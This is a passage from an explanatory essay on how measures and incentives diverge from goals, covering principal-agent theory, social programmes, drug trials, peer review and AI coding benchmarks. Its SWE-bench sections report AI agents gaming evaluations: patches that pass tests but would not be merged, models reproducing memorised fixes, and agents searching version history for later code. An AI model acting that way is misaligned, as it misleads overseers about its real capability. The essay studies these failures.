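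In the second row, the agent works two more hours than before and does much better on the measure, but produces nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without them, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even though the homeowner wants the work done on time. They suggest that this is why deadline clauses are rare in home renovation and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners keep changing the plans.

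The third row shows how much depends on the assumption that all the hours move. An agent who kept three hours on task two, perhaps out of professional pride, would produce slightly more than with no bonus at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom have a more general formula that covers such cases. Leaving out an adjustment for the risk that the agent bears, it is

best bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and d is the number of hours that each extra hour on the first task takes away from the second. In the example, an extra hour on either task is worth 5 when the agent divides the time evenly. Every hour gained by one task is lost to the other, so d is 1 and the best bonus is 5 − 5 = 0. If doing one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the bonus should be higher than B₁. Teaching basic skills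 may make it easier to teach harder ones, for instance. The dispute about teachers' pay is therefore partly a dispute about d, and the model cannot settle it without evidence from schools.

A principal has other options besides a weak bonus. If the tasks are separable, one person can do the measurable ones for a bonus and another can do the rest for a fixed wage. The principal can also limit what else the agent does during working hours, or make the agent an owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Franchisees lose money if they neglect a restaurant's long-term value, so the chain can safely give them a strong incentive to sell. This fits the model well but does not rule out other explanations.

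### What would have happened anyway

A principal who can measure an outcome perfectly may still not know whether the agent caused it. To find out, the principal needs a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened without the agent's work. Preschools in Utah became a test case in 2013, when Goldman Sachs and a family foundation agreed to invest $7 million in preschool places in a district near Salt Lake City, according to PBS's *Wall Street sees preschool as an investment opportunity when local governments don't*. They used a social impact bond, in which private investors fund a programme and get their money back, with a return, if it achieves agreed results.

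A Utah preschool programme counted 110 children as likely to need special education because they scored low on a vocabulary test before they started. Only one of them later used it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Researchers Question Success of Utah Social-Impact Bond* (2015) reports that Goldman received $260,000 for the other 109, but early-education experts questioned the result. The programme had no comparison group, so nobody knew how many of the 110 would have needed special education without preschool. Center for Global Development's *A Social Impact Bond without the Impact?* cites a forecast that about a third of children with such low scores would need it at some point. At that rate, about 37 of the 110 would have needed it, so preschool could have prevented at most about 36 cases.

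The Center for Global Development still defends the measure as good enough. Rigorous studies elsewhere have found that good preschools reduce the need for special education, and the contract capped the investors' return at five percentage points above the city's borrowing rate. The investors also stood to lose their money if more than half the children needed special education. This last protection looks weak, because if only a third would have needed it without preschool, the investors would have kept their money even if preschool had no effect.

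England had the same problem on a much larger scale. From 2012 to 2015, the Troubled Families programme paid councils up to £4,000 for each family they "turned around". Under the criterion set out in *The Troubled Families Programme (England)* (Bate and Bellis, 2019), a family qualified if an adult moved from benefits into continuous work, or if the family met targets for school attendance, antisocial behaviour and youth crime, such as a 60% fall in antisocial behaviour over six months. Councils reported success with 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 99%. The government assumed that existing services would have turned around one family in six anyway, so it paid for only five out of every six.

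The official evaluation suggests that this deduction was much too small. Bewley, George and colleagues (2016), in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, matched people in the programme with similar people outside it, many from families that had just missed the threshold for joining. They compared work, benefits, school attendance, child welfare and crime over the next 12 to 18 months. Both groups made similar progress, and the researchers found no consistent evidence that the programme had made any difference.

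The Troubled Families programme could count 99% of families as successes despite having no detectable effect, partly because troubled families have better and worse periods. A family that joins during a bad period will often improve for a while with or without help. CYP Now's *Troubled Families programme 'has little impact'* explains that the way councils recorded results let them eventually claim full payment for such a family, even if the programme had changed nothing overall.

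The evaluation has weaknesses. It covered about a quarter of the families, in 56 areas that had volunteered, and many records were incomplete. The matched groups may have differed in ways the data did not capture, and an average could hide good results in some places. Jonathan Portes, one of its four authors, had already publicly ridiculed the 99% figure. But outside academics reviewed the study, and a separate team using survey data reached much the same result. The evaluation shows that the 99% figure was not evidence of success, though it does not prove that the programme failed.

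### Whose result it was

A comparison group can show how much a whole programme added, but usually not who within it deserves the credit. Suppose two colleagues do one task each and together produce work worth 25. If either had not taken part, the work would have been worth nothing. Each can truthfully claim to have added 25, so their claims total 50, and no further measurement will show the correct way to divide the 25.

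Even if the Troubled Families programme had worked, it would have been hard to tell what had helped each family. A family might have had help from a keyworker, a school and one of the 150 job-centre advisers lent to the programme, and it might also have solved some of its problems itself. Councils could claim payment without showing which of these had mattered. The evaluators said the scheme should have required councils to show that the programme had caused the results. That would have dealt with the missing counterfactual, but it would not have shown how much each service had contributed.

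Companies sometimes respond by relying less on individual results. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms that used their own sales staff in some districts and independent agents in others. The best predictor of this choice was how hard it was to measure one person's sales, either because people sold in teams or because records were expensive to keep. Firms tended to use their own staff where measurement was hard. Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn against paying people for individual projects when they share other work with a team, because the bonus gives them a reason to neglect the shared work, where nobody can tell exactly what each person has contributed.

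### People who want different things

Success is also hard to define when the people an organisation serves disagree about what the organisation should achieve. Hart and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked whether competition could make up for the gaps in prison contracts. If prisoners could choose where to serve their sentences, prisons might attract them with drugs, gangs or easy escapes. If judges chose, some might pick bad prisons to make the punishment harsher, while others might prefer lenient ones. Prisons would then compete to please the judges, whose preferences may not match the interests of society.

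The Center for Global Development points out that the Utah bond also had two possible goals, saving the state money and helping children learn. These often go together, but the state also saves money when a child who needs special education never gets it, so a count of children kept out of special education could record a harm as a success. Someone who cared mainly about learning might be pleased with the programme even if the savings were exaggerated, because it gave children preschool that the state would not otherwise have provided.

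Bate and Bellis report a critic's complaint that nobody knew whether families in the Troubled Families programme thought their lives had been turned around. Many had not heard that the government classed them as "troubled". The complaint was about whose idea of success the programme should use, so better data on crime and school attendance would not have answered it. A principal has to settle that question before choosing a measure, and people whose idea was not chosen may reasonably still call the work a failure.

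### Code that passes its tests

Software lets us see how much verifiable and observable quality can differ, because an automated test and an experienced person can judge the same piece of work. In open-source projects, volunteers and staff called maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change, or "pull request", into the main code. They can reject it for reasons nobody wrote down beforehand, much as the owner of Hart's coal mine can decide matters the contract left out.

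Benchmarks for AI coding agents usually replace the maintainer with tests. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. As Epoch AI describes it, a model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. The benchmark then runs some tests that the change should make pass and others that should still pass.

In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The agent could not see the tests, and its work passed them all in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did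 not do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original developers had typically needed for a whole task. The study was very small, and METR's David Rein advised readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously.

METR followed it with a larger and better study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the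 maintainers than with the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Some of these changes had poor style or did not follow the project's standards, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem, and the tests had missed those faults too. The gap between the two measures was even larger when METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than those in the 2025 study that introduced the method, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrower range of lengths.

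The models in the study may have been capable of better work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after a review, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The results are also weak evidence about current models, since the newest one in the study was from 2025. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automated checks, but they agreed to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the earlier study's successful submissions.

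Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that works equally well may fail. METR found little sign of this in its own sample. Maintainers looked at some of the changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

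The 68% figure matters as much as the gap, because it means maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had once accepted. The artificial setting may partly explain this, but maintainers rated most of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. Experienced maintainers can see quality that tests miss, but their verdicts are not fully repeatable, so a contract that paid for each merged change would lead to arguments.

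The training of many AI models resembles the case of the teachers. Developers reward these models for passing automated tests, and METR suggested in 2025 that this may make them better at what tests can check than at everything else. Neither study establishes this. In the first, submissions that passed the tests had documentation and formatting problems about as often as those that failed, so there was no sign that success on the tests came at the expense of the rest. The researchers also thought that agents might be improving on the unmeasured parts at a similar pace, from a lower level.

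Some of what the tests left out would be easy to add. Software can check formatting, and a project can require every change to come with its own tests. It is much harder to write a test for whether documentation is clear or whether the next developer could easily change the code.

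## Turning a goal into a criterion

Experienced people can often recognise good work without a written rule, but a principal can't always ask them to look at every piece of it. Someone then has to write a criterion, and seven steps, taken in order, guard against the commonest mistakes:

1. State the goal in words, without numbers.
2. List possible measures of the process, the output and the outcome.
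3. For each measure, write down how it could improve while the goal does not.
4. Choose a measure.
5. Add measures of things that should not get worse.
6. Fix the criterion before any results exist.
7. Try the criterion on known good and known bad work.

The goal of a company's computer help desk, for example, is to get employees who report a problem back to work quickly. Stating this goal in words keeps it separate from any measure of it. The Texarkana contractors could not have defended teaching pupils the test answers if their agreement had described what the pupils should be able to do.

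A process measure describes how the agent works, an output measure counts what the agent produces, and an outcome measure records what changes for the people the work is meant to help. The help desk's manager might list these:

| Measure | Kind | How it could improve while the goal does not |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until the first reply | Process | Technicians send an automatic reply that solves nothing |
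| Requests closed per week | Output | Technicians close requests early, or split one problem into three |
| Share of people who report the same problem again within two weeks | Outcome | People give up and borrow a colleague's laptop |

Every measure can be gamed, as the last column shows, and adding more measures would not change that. The manager is looking for one that is harder to game than to improve honestly. Repeat reports are the best choice of the three because driving people to give up takes time and leads to complaints, whereas an automatic reply takes no effort.

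The last column also shows why the manager should track how many people ask for help, since that number will fall if people are giving up. SWE-bench Verified similarly checks that a code change doesn't break tests that passed before it. The help desk's criterion might be that, from April to June, fewer than 10% of people report the same problem again within two weeks, and the number asking for help falls by no more than 10%.

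Before April, the manager can test the measure on ten old requests that experienced technicians agree went well and ten that they agree went badly. If some of the bad ones count as successes, the manager can still change the measure without anyone suspecting that the change is meant to make a disappointing result look better.

### Direction and noise

Choosing a measure is the hardest step, and people often judge measures mainly by their precision. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk is the part that depends on luck. Distortion is the extent to which the measure rewards a different mix of work from the one the principal wants.

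Suppose that the work consists of several tasks. Let a be the list of the agent's efforts on them, f the list of what a unit of effort on each task adds to the goal, and g the list of what it adds to the measure. Leaving luck aside for now,

value = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

measure = g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …

Effort costs the agent ½(a₁² + a₂² + …), so each extra unit on a task is more tiring than the last. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of b for each point on the measure. The agent does best by choosing a = b × g, which means that the measure decides how the agent divides the effort and the bonus decides only how much effort there is. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort, is

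b(f·g) − ½b²(g·g)

This is largest when b = (f·g)/(g·g), where it comes to (f·g)²/2(g·g). A principal who could direct the effort personally would choose a = f and get ½(f·f). Dividing the first amount by the second gives

share of the possible surplus = (f·g)² / ((f·f)(g·g)) = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g if we draw them as arrows.

Suppose that two tasks matter equally, so f = (1, 1), but the measure covers only the first, so g = (1, 0). The best bonus is 1, which leads the agent to put one unit of effort into the first task and none into the second. This produces value of 1 at a cost of ½. One unit of effort on each task would have produced value of 2 at a cost of 1, so half of the possible surplus is lost, which matches the formula for an angle of 45 degrees. A larger bonus reduces the surplus further. With a bonus of 2, the agent puts two units of effort into the first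 task, which produces value of 2 at a cost of 2 and leaves no surplus.

The principal can recover most of the loss with a fairly crude measure of the neglected task. If the measure gives that task half its proper weight, so that g = (1, ½), the share rises from 50% to 90%.

The angle also depends on what the agent can do. Suppose a measure covers both tasks perfectly, and the agent then discovers a trick that adds three points to the measure for each unit of effort but nothing to the goal. With the trick as a third task, f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 1, 3), and the share falls from 100% to 18%, even though the measure hasn't changed. A measure that worked well for one agent may therefore fail with a more inventive one.

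Luck matters because most people dislike pay that depends on it, and the principal has to compensate them. In the standard version of this model, luck multiplies the share by a second factor, (g·g)/(g·g + R), where R is larger when the measure is noisier or the agent dislikes risk more. If R is 1, a noisy measure that covers both tasks evenly yields 67% of the possible surplus, compared with 50% for a noiseless measure of one task. If R is 3, the noisy measure yields only 40%, so the noiseless one is better. Collecting more data can reduce the noise but doesn't change the angle.

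Neither half of the model reliably gives exact numbers. It predicts that employers will use weaker incentives where luck plays a larger part, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) casts doubt on the evidence for this. A principal also rarely knows f. The third step of the procedure estimates the angle without numbers, because each entry in the last column is a direction in which effort would raise the measure without advancing the goal.

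### Early results and late ones

Often the best measure of a goal is available only after a long wait, and an early measure looks like a reasonable substitute. In the 1980s, doctors treating heart attack patients had a substitute that seemed excellent, which was whether a drug suppressed ventricular extra beats. In these beats, a lower chamber of the heart contracts before it has filled, and a heart attack can cause them by damaging the heart's electrical system. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the reasoning that extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, so a drug that suppresses them should save lives.

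Flecainide and encainide suppressed extra heartbeats well. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the FDA had approved flecainide in 1985 for a different rhythm disorder, although early safety data linked it to new rhythm problems, especially in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra beats prevented sudden death. Its investigators enrolled people who had survived a heart attack, had frequent extra beats and had already responded to one of the drugs. Judged by suppression alone, treatment had therefore already succeeded in every participant. The investigators then gave some participants the drug and others a placebo.

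The investigators stopped giving both drugs in 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) had died after an average of ten months. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, but there were 43 such deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early with more deaths among treated patients, even though that drug suppressed extra beats too.

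Tracking more safety outcomes would not necessarily have exposed the danger, because fainting, the need for a pacemaker and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups. Only a comparison of deaths in the two groups revealed it.

A surrogate outcome is safe to rely on if the treatment affects the later outcome almost entirely through the surrogate. A drug can reduce extra heartbeats and still harm the heart in some other way, so it isn't enough that patients with more extra beats are more likely to die. Doctors can rarely rule out such harm by reasoning about the mechanism, so they need earlier trials in which similar treatments, given to similar patients, changed the surrogate and the later outcome by matching amounts. Someone also has to keep recording the later outcome, or no one will find out if the surrogate was misleading.

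The requirement that patients be similar also applies to evidence of harm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result, without direct evidence, to people with quite different heart conditions. Commercial interests can also influence which surrogates people trust. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Holman's argument that the whole episode was a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's money shaped the evidence.

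Early measures are still useful for deciding what to try next, where a wrong choice does little harm. A principal who uses one to make the final decision is relying on the early outcome to predict the later one. For the help desk, it is reasonable to rely on two weeks without a repeat report, since a manager who is wrong will soon hear about it. For a drug that healthy-looking people will take for years, relying on an early measure requires much stronger evidence.

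### Fixing the criterion first

Psychology offers an unusually direct comparison between work judged by a criterion fixed in advance and work judged after the results are known. Researchers submit an ordinary paper with its results, and journals tend to prefer results that support the hypothesis. In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the question, hypothesis and methods before the researchers collect any data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow their plan.

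*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that the comparison can't identify the cause of the gap. The obvious explanation is that researchers and journals were hiding or reworking failures. But researchers may also save their riskier ideas for Registered Reports because they know the journal will publish a failure, and more careful researchers may choose the format. Either kind of selection would produce a gap even if the format changed nobody's behaviour.

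O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, answers part of this objection. She matched each of 170 Registered Reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on the closest topic she could find, and counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. On average, the results at least partly supported 78% of the hypotheses in an ordinary paper and 46% in a Registered Report. Differences between journals therefore can't explain most of the gap. But O'Mahony could not match papers on how risky their hypotheses were, and she knew which kind of paper she was reading when she classified the results.

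A little arithmetic gives a stronger reply. If a share p of the hypotheses that psychologists test are true, and their studies detect a true effect 80% of the time (a common standard) and wrongly report a false one 5% of the time, then

share of positive results = p × 80% + (1 − p) × 5%

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the results would be positive. If half were true, the formula would give about 43%, close to what Scheel and colleagues found in Registered Reports. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to be right almost every time and run studies that almost never missed a real effect. Riskier hypotheses could explain the low figure for Registered Reports, but not the high figure for ordinary papers.

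Fixing the criterion first may not make research duller. Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) describes a study in which researchers rated Registered Reports and comparable ordinary papers on 19 qualities. Registered Reports did better overall, most clearly on rigour, and the raters found no clear difference in novelty or creativity. This evidence is also observational. The format suits researchers who already have a hypothesis to test, so it would not have helped Euler's contemporaries work out what their question was.

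Writing down a plan achieves little if nobody checks whether researchers follow it. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published studies fully followed their registered plans. In medicine, *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a finding that only 13% of trials published outcomes completely consistent with their registered ones. Most left out some planned outcomes and added new ones. With Registered Reports, reviewers check this before publication.

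A plan can also be too vague to check. O'Mahony expected the hypotheses in Registered Reports to be easier to identify than those in ordinary papers, but found no significant difference. She cites a study of registered plans in which readers' agreement on the number of hypotheses was as low as 14%. If two readers can't agree on what the researchers predicted, the researchers have some freedom to decide later what that was.

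### Criteria that fail good work

A principal can fix a criterion early, follow it faithfully and still have chosen a bad one. In 2024, OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The new benchmark then became a standard test of AI coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious faults in many of the problems that had passed this review.

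The headline figure of 59.4% is the share of problems with serious faults among the 138 that OpenAI audited, out of 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose those 138 because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each one, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 problems, about 16% of the benchmark. Faulty problems were probably more common in the audited group than in the rest, because models fail problems that a fault has made impossible.

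The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a programmer who solved the problem perfectly but chose another name would have failed. In a further 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

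If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9% and their progress had slowed, which could easily have looked like a limit on what the models could do.

Some models did know details that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that was missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then tested models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. The problems came from public code, which AI developers use for training, so a model could gain points by having seen the answers. OpenAI stopped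 reporting its scores on the benchmark.

The seventh step of the procedure could have caught many of the faulty tests, if the people applying it had used enough examples. Each problem came with one known good solution, the original programmer's, and the tests accepted it, but programmers had written the tests with that solution in mind. A better trial would use several correct solutions, written independently, as well as known bad work, including cheating. NIST describes AI agents working on this same benchmark that searched a project's version history and found information about later versions of the code.

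OpenAI's engineers audited problems that a model had failed, so they were likely to find tests that rejected good work but miss tests that accepted bad work. METR's maintainers found many of the latter by reading solutions that had passed.

OpenAI had recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later found similar problems with it. In OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and software engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Even by the lower count, only 73% of the tasks were sound, so the best model, which had scored 80.3%, must have passed some broken ones. The engineers judged that nearly one task in ten had tests so incomplete that an unfinished solution could pass.

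### Agents that write tests

If writing a good test takes this much work, principals will be tempted to hand the job to AI. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They asked an agent running Muse Spark 1.1 to build ten-task benchmarks for AI research agents and improve them over ten rounds. After each round, the agent saw how two AI models had done on the tasks. They wanted the benchmarks to be difficult but fair.

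Difficulty alone would have been an easy criterion to game, since an agent can make every model fail by setting impossible tasks. Li and colleagues therefore required the agent to supply its own solution to each benchmark, which had to score at least 0.9 out of 1 before any other model tried the tasks. An AI judge also reviewed each version for faults, such as tasks that were not feasible or did not measure what they were supposed to. One version had a promisingly low score of 47.4 out of 100, but the judge rejected it as unfeasible. In another case, models got nearly everything right because files that the agent described as neutral evidence contained the answers, though from the scores alone the benchmark would have looked merely too easy.

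The researchers varied how much direction a person gave the agent. In one run, the agent had none and chose its own subject. In others, a person gave it a one-sentence aim, or a detailed specification with a selected set of sources. The question in Rebuttal Bench is whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. The task in Graveyard Bench is to propose research ideas that past evidence has not ruled out. The table gives the scores, out of 100, of two models whose results the agent never saw. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark.

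| Benchmark and human direction | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no direction | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed | 39.1 | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench, one sentence | 75.4 | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench, detailed | 52 | 84.4 |

A one-sentence aim made little difference to Nemotron, while detailed direction made both benchmarks much harder for it. The effect on Claude Opus 5, the stronger model, was smaller. It lost about six points on Graveyard Bench, less than a single task is worth.

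The detailed direction gave the agent better instructions and better sources together, so this comparison can't show which helped. There was also only one run without direction, and the agent chose its subject. A further experiment, on a third benchmark about hidden bugs in AI training code, separates the two more clearly. After five rounds with little progress, Li and colleagues split the run in two and gave one copy three instructions: set jobs that take several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and grade solutions by how the repaired code behaves. Nemotron scored 48.8 on the benchmark built by the instructed copy and 83.8 on the one built by the other. Both copies had the same sources, so the instructions seem to have mattered, though this was a single pair of runs.

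The quality checks were also less independent than they look. The agent wrote both the tasks and the known good solution, so a test that demanded one arbitrary approach could have passed the checks, much as in SWE-bench Verified. The agent and the judge were both Muse Spark 1.1, so the judge might have missed the same flaws. Meta already had stronger models by then, and Li and colleagues expect the need for direction to change as models improve. They are less confident about choosing which problems are worth making difficult, which they call "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

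### Working without a target

Some principals would do better to stop before the sixth step and set no numerical target. The historian Jerry Muller and the philosopher Onora O'Neill have criticised managing professional work by numbers. Economists make a narrower case for low-powered incentives, meaning a fixed wage or a small bonus.

When a bonus leads managers to neglect the badly measured part of their job, adding a second target doesn't always correct the neglect. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues that raising the reward for the badly measured part leads to more gaming.

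One alternative is to choose people who already care about the neglected part. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) considers a company that wants both profit and a good effect on society, but can measure profit much better than social effect. It shows that the company may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about society than the investors do. The company can then offer a strong bonus for profit, because the manager's concern for society counteracts the pressure to neglect it. A target may therefore do little harm if the right person is working towards it. The result is theoretical and assumes that the company can tell which candidates really care, even though every candidate has a reason to claim they do.

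Whether a bad target is worse than none depends on what the agent would do without it. In the model behind Baker's formula, an agent with no bonus does nothing, and effort on one task takes nothing away from another. A well-chosen bonus on a distorted measure achieves less than one on an undistorted measure would, but it never leaves the principal worse off than no bonus. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent will do some work for a fixed wage, and a bonus can pull that effort away from tasks that matter. The case against targets is therefore strongest for people who would do the job reasonably well anyway, whose work is mostly hard to measure, and whose time is limited. Many nurses, teachers and researchers fit this description. The case is much weaker where the agent doesn't care about the goal, or where nobody competent is close enough to notice bad work.

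A principal can also measure something without setting a target for it. The help desk's manager could check repeat reports each month to see which problems recur, and pay technicians the same whatever the figure. Campbell argued that the pressure to corrupt a measure grows with its use in decisions, so the figure should stay more accurate this way. The technicians may still suspect that it will affect their careers, and the manager has to resist using it that way. Without any measurement, results can be hard to judge, as the National Audit Office found when it could not tell whether departmental reorganisations had been worth the money.

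Developers who train AI systems by reinforcement learning need a target, because the training requires a score for every attempt. They can choose where the score comes from, but for work that no test covers well, it usually has to come from the judgement of a person or another model.

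## Scoring by expert judgement

Suppose a funder has twenty research proposals and enough money for five. No test can pick the five, so the funder has to ask experts. The experts could score each proposal, pick the better of two proposals at a time, or check each one against a checklist. These methods differ in how much time and money they take and in the mistakes they encourage.

### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

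With absolute scoring, a judge reads each proposal and gives it a number, perhaps from 1 to 10. This takes one reading per proposal, and it can show that only three of the twenty deserve any money. But judges often use the same scale differently. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models each reviewed the same five AI-written papers twice. Both rated the papers higher on correctness than on novelty or clarity, but Gemini 4 Argon's scores averaged 5.4 out of 10 and Muse Wonder's averaged 4.1. If a funder split its proposals between these two reviewers, a proposal's chances would depend partly on which one read it.

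Some judges approve almost everything. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, correctly identified all of the proposals that experts considered sound, but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. When prompted to be harsher, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. The harsher prompt helped overall, raising the average of the two rates from 53% to 65%.

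In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two proposals and picks the better one. A harsh judge is harsh to both, so harshness no longer matters. The drawback is the number of comparisons, since twenty proposals make 190 pairs. Judges can skip most of them if we assume that each proposal has a strength, and that

chance of preferring A to B = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, judges should prefer A 75% of the time. A computer can find the strengths that best fit the choices the judges made, and so rank two proposals that nobody compared directly. This works badly if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of strengths fits those choices. The ranking also can't show whether even the best proposal is worth funding.

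Pairs of items used to test judgement can contain clues unrelated to quality. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of paired good and bad designs, books and other items in which the better item was on the same side in about 92% of pairs. A model could have scored about 92% by always choosing that side. Wu and colleagues fixed this by randomising the sides, and also removed clues from the file names.

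Who compares the pairs also matters. Todd cites a 2026 New York Times quiz in which readers preferred AI-generated text to famous novelists' writing more than half the time. The quiz is good evidence of what those readers liked, but a literary prize would need different judges.

A rubric breaks the judgement into points, each with a weight, and the score is the total weight of the points that the work meets. Experts have to spend time writing it, but less experienced judges, or AI models, can then apply it. Its usual fault is that strengths on minor points can make up for a fatal weakness. If a rubric has ten equally weighted points, and one is that the data can answer the question, a proposal with useless data can still score 90%. A funder can avoid this by rejecting any proposal that fails that point, whatever its score.

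A funder can combine any of these methods with blind review, in which the judges don't know whose work they are reading, so a famous name can't raise the score. The funder needs independent judges with the right expertise, and they may know much less about the work than someone who watched it happen. At conferences, AI may do some of the judging. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which detects AI-generated text, that about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI.

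### How often experts agree

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested how far its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers sent a random 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* gives the results for the 166 papers that both committees finished reviewing:

| | First committee accepted | First committee rejected |
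|---|---|---|
| Second committee accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Second committee rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 74% of papers. This sounds respectable, but each committee rejected about three-quarters of the papers, so they would have agreed on 61% even if both had chosen at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

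Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The two committees agreed on 74% of papers, and chance would predict 61%, so the score is (0.74 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed much more about weak papers, and the second committee rejected 82% of the papers that the first rejected.

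NeurIPS repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with 35% if they had chosen at random, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. As in the first experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process. Reviewing was already fairly arbitrary, and it had not become noticeably more so as the field grew.

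Differences in how harsh reviewers are explain little of their disagreement. *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024) divides the variation in individual scores into three parts: differences between papers that reviewers agree on (1.28), differences in reviewers' harshness (0.24), and everything else (1.27). Correcting every score for its reviewer's harshness would remove less than a tenth of the variation. Most of the remaining disagreement is about particular papers, and changing the scale won't remove it.

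Disagreement also limits what a score can tell us. Suppose that a panel's score is the true quality of the paper plus an error, and that two panels make independent errors of the same typical size. If quality varies by Q and the errors by E, the correlation between the two panels' scores is

r = Q / (Q + E)

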